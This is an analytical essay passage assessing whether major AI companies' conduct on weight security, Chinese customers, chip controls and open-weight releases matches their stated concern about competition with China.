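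A step that also serves a company's interests is weak evidence that the company believes the argument, because it might well take the step anyway. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of companies that believe the argument would back chip controls, and that 60% of other companies in the same business would too, because the controls hamper competitors. Learning that a company backs the controls would then multiply the odds that it believes the argument by 90/60, or 1.5. If half of the believers but only 5% of the others would turn away a large paying customer, a refusal would multiply the odds by ten.

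### Guarding the weights

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights. Nvidia made the same promise in September. The promise was voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

Earlier that year a hacker had got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told neither the public nor law enforcement, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Lu observes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that if a lone hacker could get in, a hostile state probably could too. Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to keep China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him and denies that the memo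 was the reason.

Altman took the danger seriously in public. He said on a podcast in March 2024 that he expected states to try to steal OpenAI's models. That July, three weeks after The New York Times revealed the breach, he asked in The Washington Post for better protection of American labs. A company that feared Chinese spies had good reason to call the FBI about any intruder, since it could easily have been wrong about who he was. OpenAI has strengthened its defenses since the breach, and in June 2024 it added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board.

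The clearest known theft that might have benefited China happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while he was setting up an AI company in China. Google referred the case to law enforcement, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Designs for computing systems may help a Chinese lab for longer than the weights of one model would.

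Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, with more than 100 controls, including limits on how much data can leave its systems. Shortly before, it had changed its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop insiders working for a foreign state. Ding's case shows how much an employee can take. Anthropic had also promised to pause if it couldn't protect its weights to the required level, but it dropped that promise in 2026. It later postponed a training run, partly to secure the weights, which is some evidence that it will still delay its work for security.

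In 2023 Chinese state hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's security to read the email of senior American officials, and a federal review board judged the intrusion preventable. Lu notes that Amodei cited the hack that year as evidence that foreign states steal whatever is valuable enough. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems. The company ended the practice within days.

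| Company | Protecting weights and secrets | Reporting threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly: stricter standard since May 2025, but it excludes insiders working for a state | Yes: in November 2025 it disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude |
| OpenAI | Partly: Lu describes the 2023 breach; tighter oversight from June 2024 | Partly: kept the 2023 breach quiet, but published a report on state-backed hackers in February 2024 |
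| Google | Partly: 2023 pledge, but Ding copied files in 2022 and 2023 | Yes: it took Ding's theft to law enforcement |
| Meta | Partly: 2023 pledge covers only unreleased models; its first Llama leaked in March 2023 | Yes: it announced the removal of a large Chinese influence network in August 2023 |
| Microsoft | Partly: 2023 pledge and email hack; it stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025 | Yes: it worked with OpenAI on the February 2024 report |
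| Nvidia | 2023 pledge; no clear public evidence beyond it | No clear public evidence |

The companies differ little on either test, and passing is weaker evidence than it seems. A lab would guard its weights even if it had no opinion about China, because losing them would mean losing its business. Only spending on protection against state spies beyond what the business needs would be good evidence that a lab is applying the argument, and according to the RAND report that Anthropic cited in 2026, the highest standard of protection is out of reach for now. Disclosing Chinese attacks is easy for a company that is asking Washington for help against China. OpenAI's silence in 2023 is the most informative case, because speaking up would have been embarrassing and there was no proven link to China to offset the embarrassment.

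### Turning customers away

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in China, but many developers there gained access by disguising their location, and some did so without disguising it. In June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would start blocking their access to its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that the reason for the move was unclear. OpenAI said only that it was taking "additional steps" against traffic from regions it doesn't support, so it did not publicly justify the move by competition with China.

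On the day the news spread, Microsoft's official account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, published instructions for moving to Azure, its cloud platform, which sold the same models to businesses in China. Lu attributes the difference to incentives, since Microsoft sets sales targets for every region and OpenAI had none. Chinese labs also tried to win OpenAI's customers, with Zhipu offering developers 150 million free tokens.

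Anthropic had already excluded China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization controlled by companies from China or another excluded region, wherever it operates. This includes any business in which such companies hold more than half the shares. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force these companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their employees want. It also mentioned distillation and the danger that they would compete with American companies, which include Anthropic.

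An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ban on sales to Chinese firms would cost it "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic had reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion that August. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, the ban would cost about 2% to 6% of revenue. Nobody outside the company has checked the figure. Two days before the ban, Anthropic had announced a funding round that included Qatar's sovereign fund, so it was stricter about its customers than about its investors.

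In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they were supplying AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, the sales were legal because American rules restrict access to certain top models but do not forbid selling AI software to the listed companies. OpenAI said it allows "certain companies" with Chinese owners to use its tools in countries where it can monitor them.

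In June, OpenAI had suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and reported the matter to the US government. It revealed the suspension after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Anthropic's rule fits the China argument better than OpenAI's, which depends mainly on where the customer is, because Beijing also has power over Alibaba outside China.

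Google replied that its terms forbid distillation and that sophisticated customers can get around geographic limits. They can get around ownership limits too. Nine months after Anthropic's ban, Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has admitted that the ban is hard to enforce. Still, a company that has to open thousands of fake accounts pays more for each answer than one with a contract, and it risks losing access.

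Microsoft's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. ByteDance is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, largely to use OpenAI's models, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*. Azure's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025. Microsoft uses automated monitoring to catch customers who build competing products, but it doesn't watch its Chinese customers more closely than others. OpenAI has privately complained to Microsoft that it does too little to prevent distillation.

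In November 2026 The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on AI from Microsoft. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, accused American companies of "playing both sides". Microsoft answered that it enforces its terms, obeys the law and honors its agreements with partners.

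Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so refusing ByteDance would cost it less than half a percent of its revenue. By Anthropic's figures, its own ban cost it a share at least four times as large. The spread view gives Microsoft a coherent defense, because ByteDance pays an American company for American models, and much of what Chinese companies spend on them supports their business outside China. But ByteDance also trains its own models and can learn from OpenAI's answers, so the sale may reduce its dependence on American models over time.

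OpenAI could have tried to stop these sales by contract. Its agreements with Microsoft already keep its models out of data centers in China because of fears of theft, so Chinese customers use them over the internet from data centers in places such as Singapore. When the two companies revised their partnership in April 2026, Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI asked for a limit on Chinese customers, or what it would have had to give up to get one.

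### Chips and open weights

The next table covers the steps that can cost a company sales.

| Company | Chip controls | Chinese-controlled customers | Open release | Cost borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supports: Hindustan Times, July 2026, reports its call for a ban on sales to Chinese AI companies | Refuses since September 2025 | Publishes no Claude weights; The Decoder, July 2026, reports its call for tests of all powerful models | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own account |
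| OpenAI | Supports strict controls on China in its March 2025 submission | Blocks access from China since 2024; Il Sole 24 Ore, July 2026, reports sales in Singapore | Released open-weight models in August 2025 after testing them for misuse | No published figure |
| Google | Supports "balanced" controls in its March 2025 submission, but objects to burdens on American cloud companies | Il Sole 24 Ore, July 2026: sells in Singapore and Hong Kong | Publishes its smaller models; signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions | None known |
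| Meta | Transformer, 2026: its trade group opposes tighter controls | Llama's weights are open to download | Framework of February 2025 rules out releasing models it considers too dangerous; signed the letter | None known |
| Microsoft | Same trade group, but backed a bill in November 2025 to put American chip buyers first | The Straits Times, June 2026: sells to ByteDance and others | Signed the letter | Office closures and staff moves, mostly for other reasons |
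| Nvidia | Opposes | Wants to sell | Signed the letter | Lost Chinese sales because of the controls, against its wishes |

The July 2026 letter asked officials not to impose "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Signing it doesn't amount to releasing a dangerous model, so the table doesn't show that any of these companies failed the fourth test. There is no agreement on how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. The signatories also defended distillation as a standard technique and wanted the law to punish only direct misappropriation. OpenAI signed later than the others. The Decoder reports claims that it was still lobbying against open weights, which would mean it was telling different audiences different things.

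In most of the table's entries on chips, the company's position fits its interests as a seller or buyer. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest American customers, backed a bill that would have made Nvidia offer scarce chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Oracle, a founding investor in Stargate, is not in the table, but it has a deal to rent top chips to Tencent, according to 80,000 Hours.

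### Reading the record both ways

A skeptic can explain every entry for Anthropic by self-interest. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers excludes some of the companies most likely to copy its models. It sells access to closed models, so it profits from keeping weights private. Mandatory tests might burden open-weight developers more, since they can't recall a model after releasing it. The Decoder reports that critics already accuse Anthropic of talking down open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper competition.

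Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain as self-interest. OpenAI and Google face the same threat from distillation but kept selling to Chinese-owned companies, which suggests self-protection alone does not lead a lab to give up that revenue. They may have had more to lose, though, and neither has published its sales to such customers. Amodei also made his North Korea comparison two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

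The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that Amodei once declined to use the China argument when it would have helped the company commercially. In the summer of 2026, American officials were considering making it harder for American companies to use Chinese open-weight models, which are often much cheaper than Claude. Amodei wrote that a ban would not stop bad actors. He added that it "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal. His critics might answer that he risked little by opposing a measure that others were promoting, but he did not need to speak against it.

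Controls have also hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to the company's most powerful models. Fortune (2026) reports that, under the American interpretation of the rules, Anthropic could not offer the models to foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees, so it suspended them for everyone. This is weaker evidence of conviction than the customer ban because the government imposed the restriction. But Amodei's warnings about his own models had helped bring about the order, and he repeated his warnings about powerful models the following month.

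Meta's open releases are also compatible with a sincere fear of China. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that China would steal closed weights anyway, which would make secrecy pointless. Chinese military researchers used Llama, but Meta's policy also gave American companies and universities free models. Meta had begun publishing weights before it presented them as a way to beat China. Its business doesn't depend on selling access to models, so it gave up less revenue by publishing them than OpenAI would.

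Nvidia's interests and its stated beliefs support the same policy in nearly every case, so its conduct can't show which of them motivates the company. The same is true of Anthropic on chip controls.

### What selective use would look like

A company uses the argument selectively if it cites China to justify steps that make it money but avoids steps that would protect the lead over China at least as well and cost it money. The fairest test compares two steps that affect the lead similarly but have opposite effects on profit. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese developers' access to data when it defended fair use. It could also have kept its models' answers from Alibaba's subsidiaries, but it did not suspend them until June 2026. This looks selective, but the case is incomplete without knowing when OpenAI began selling to the subsidiaries, how much it earned from them, and whether it monitored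 them as closely as it says.

Microsoft's pattern is clearer when judged by the view that democracies must keep the lead, and much less clear when judged by the spread view that Smith defended in the Senate. The spread view is convenient for a company with customers on both sides, but it can be checked. If selling to ByteDance makes ByteDance dependent, it should rely more on American models over time. If it instead buys OpenAI's answers for a few years and then replaces them with its own, Microsoft will have helped a competitor catch up.

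The timing of a company's warnings would be another sign. If it began warning about China just after losing its business there, or stopped after regaining access, it would be following its revenue. Google and Facebook don't fit this pattern neatly, since Facebook's warnings came before its last attempt to enter China and Google's came years after Dragonfly. A rule change now would be stronger evidence, for example if Google started excluding Chinese-owned customers while they were still paying, or if Anthropic readmitted them after a bad quarter.

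Anthropic will find its ban harder to keep as the sums involved grow. ByteDance alone now spends more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, several times what Anthropic said it was giving up in 2025. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, and they may want a share of that money.
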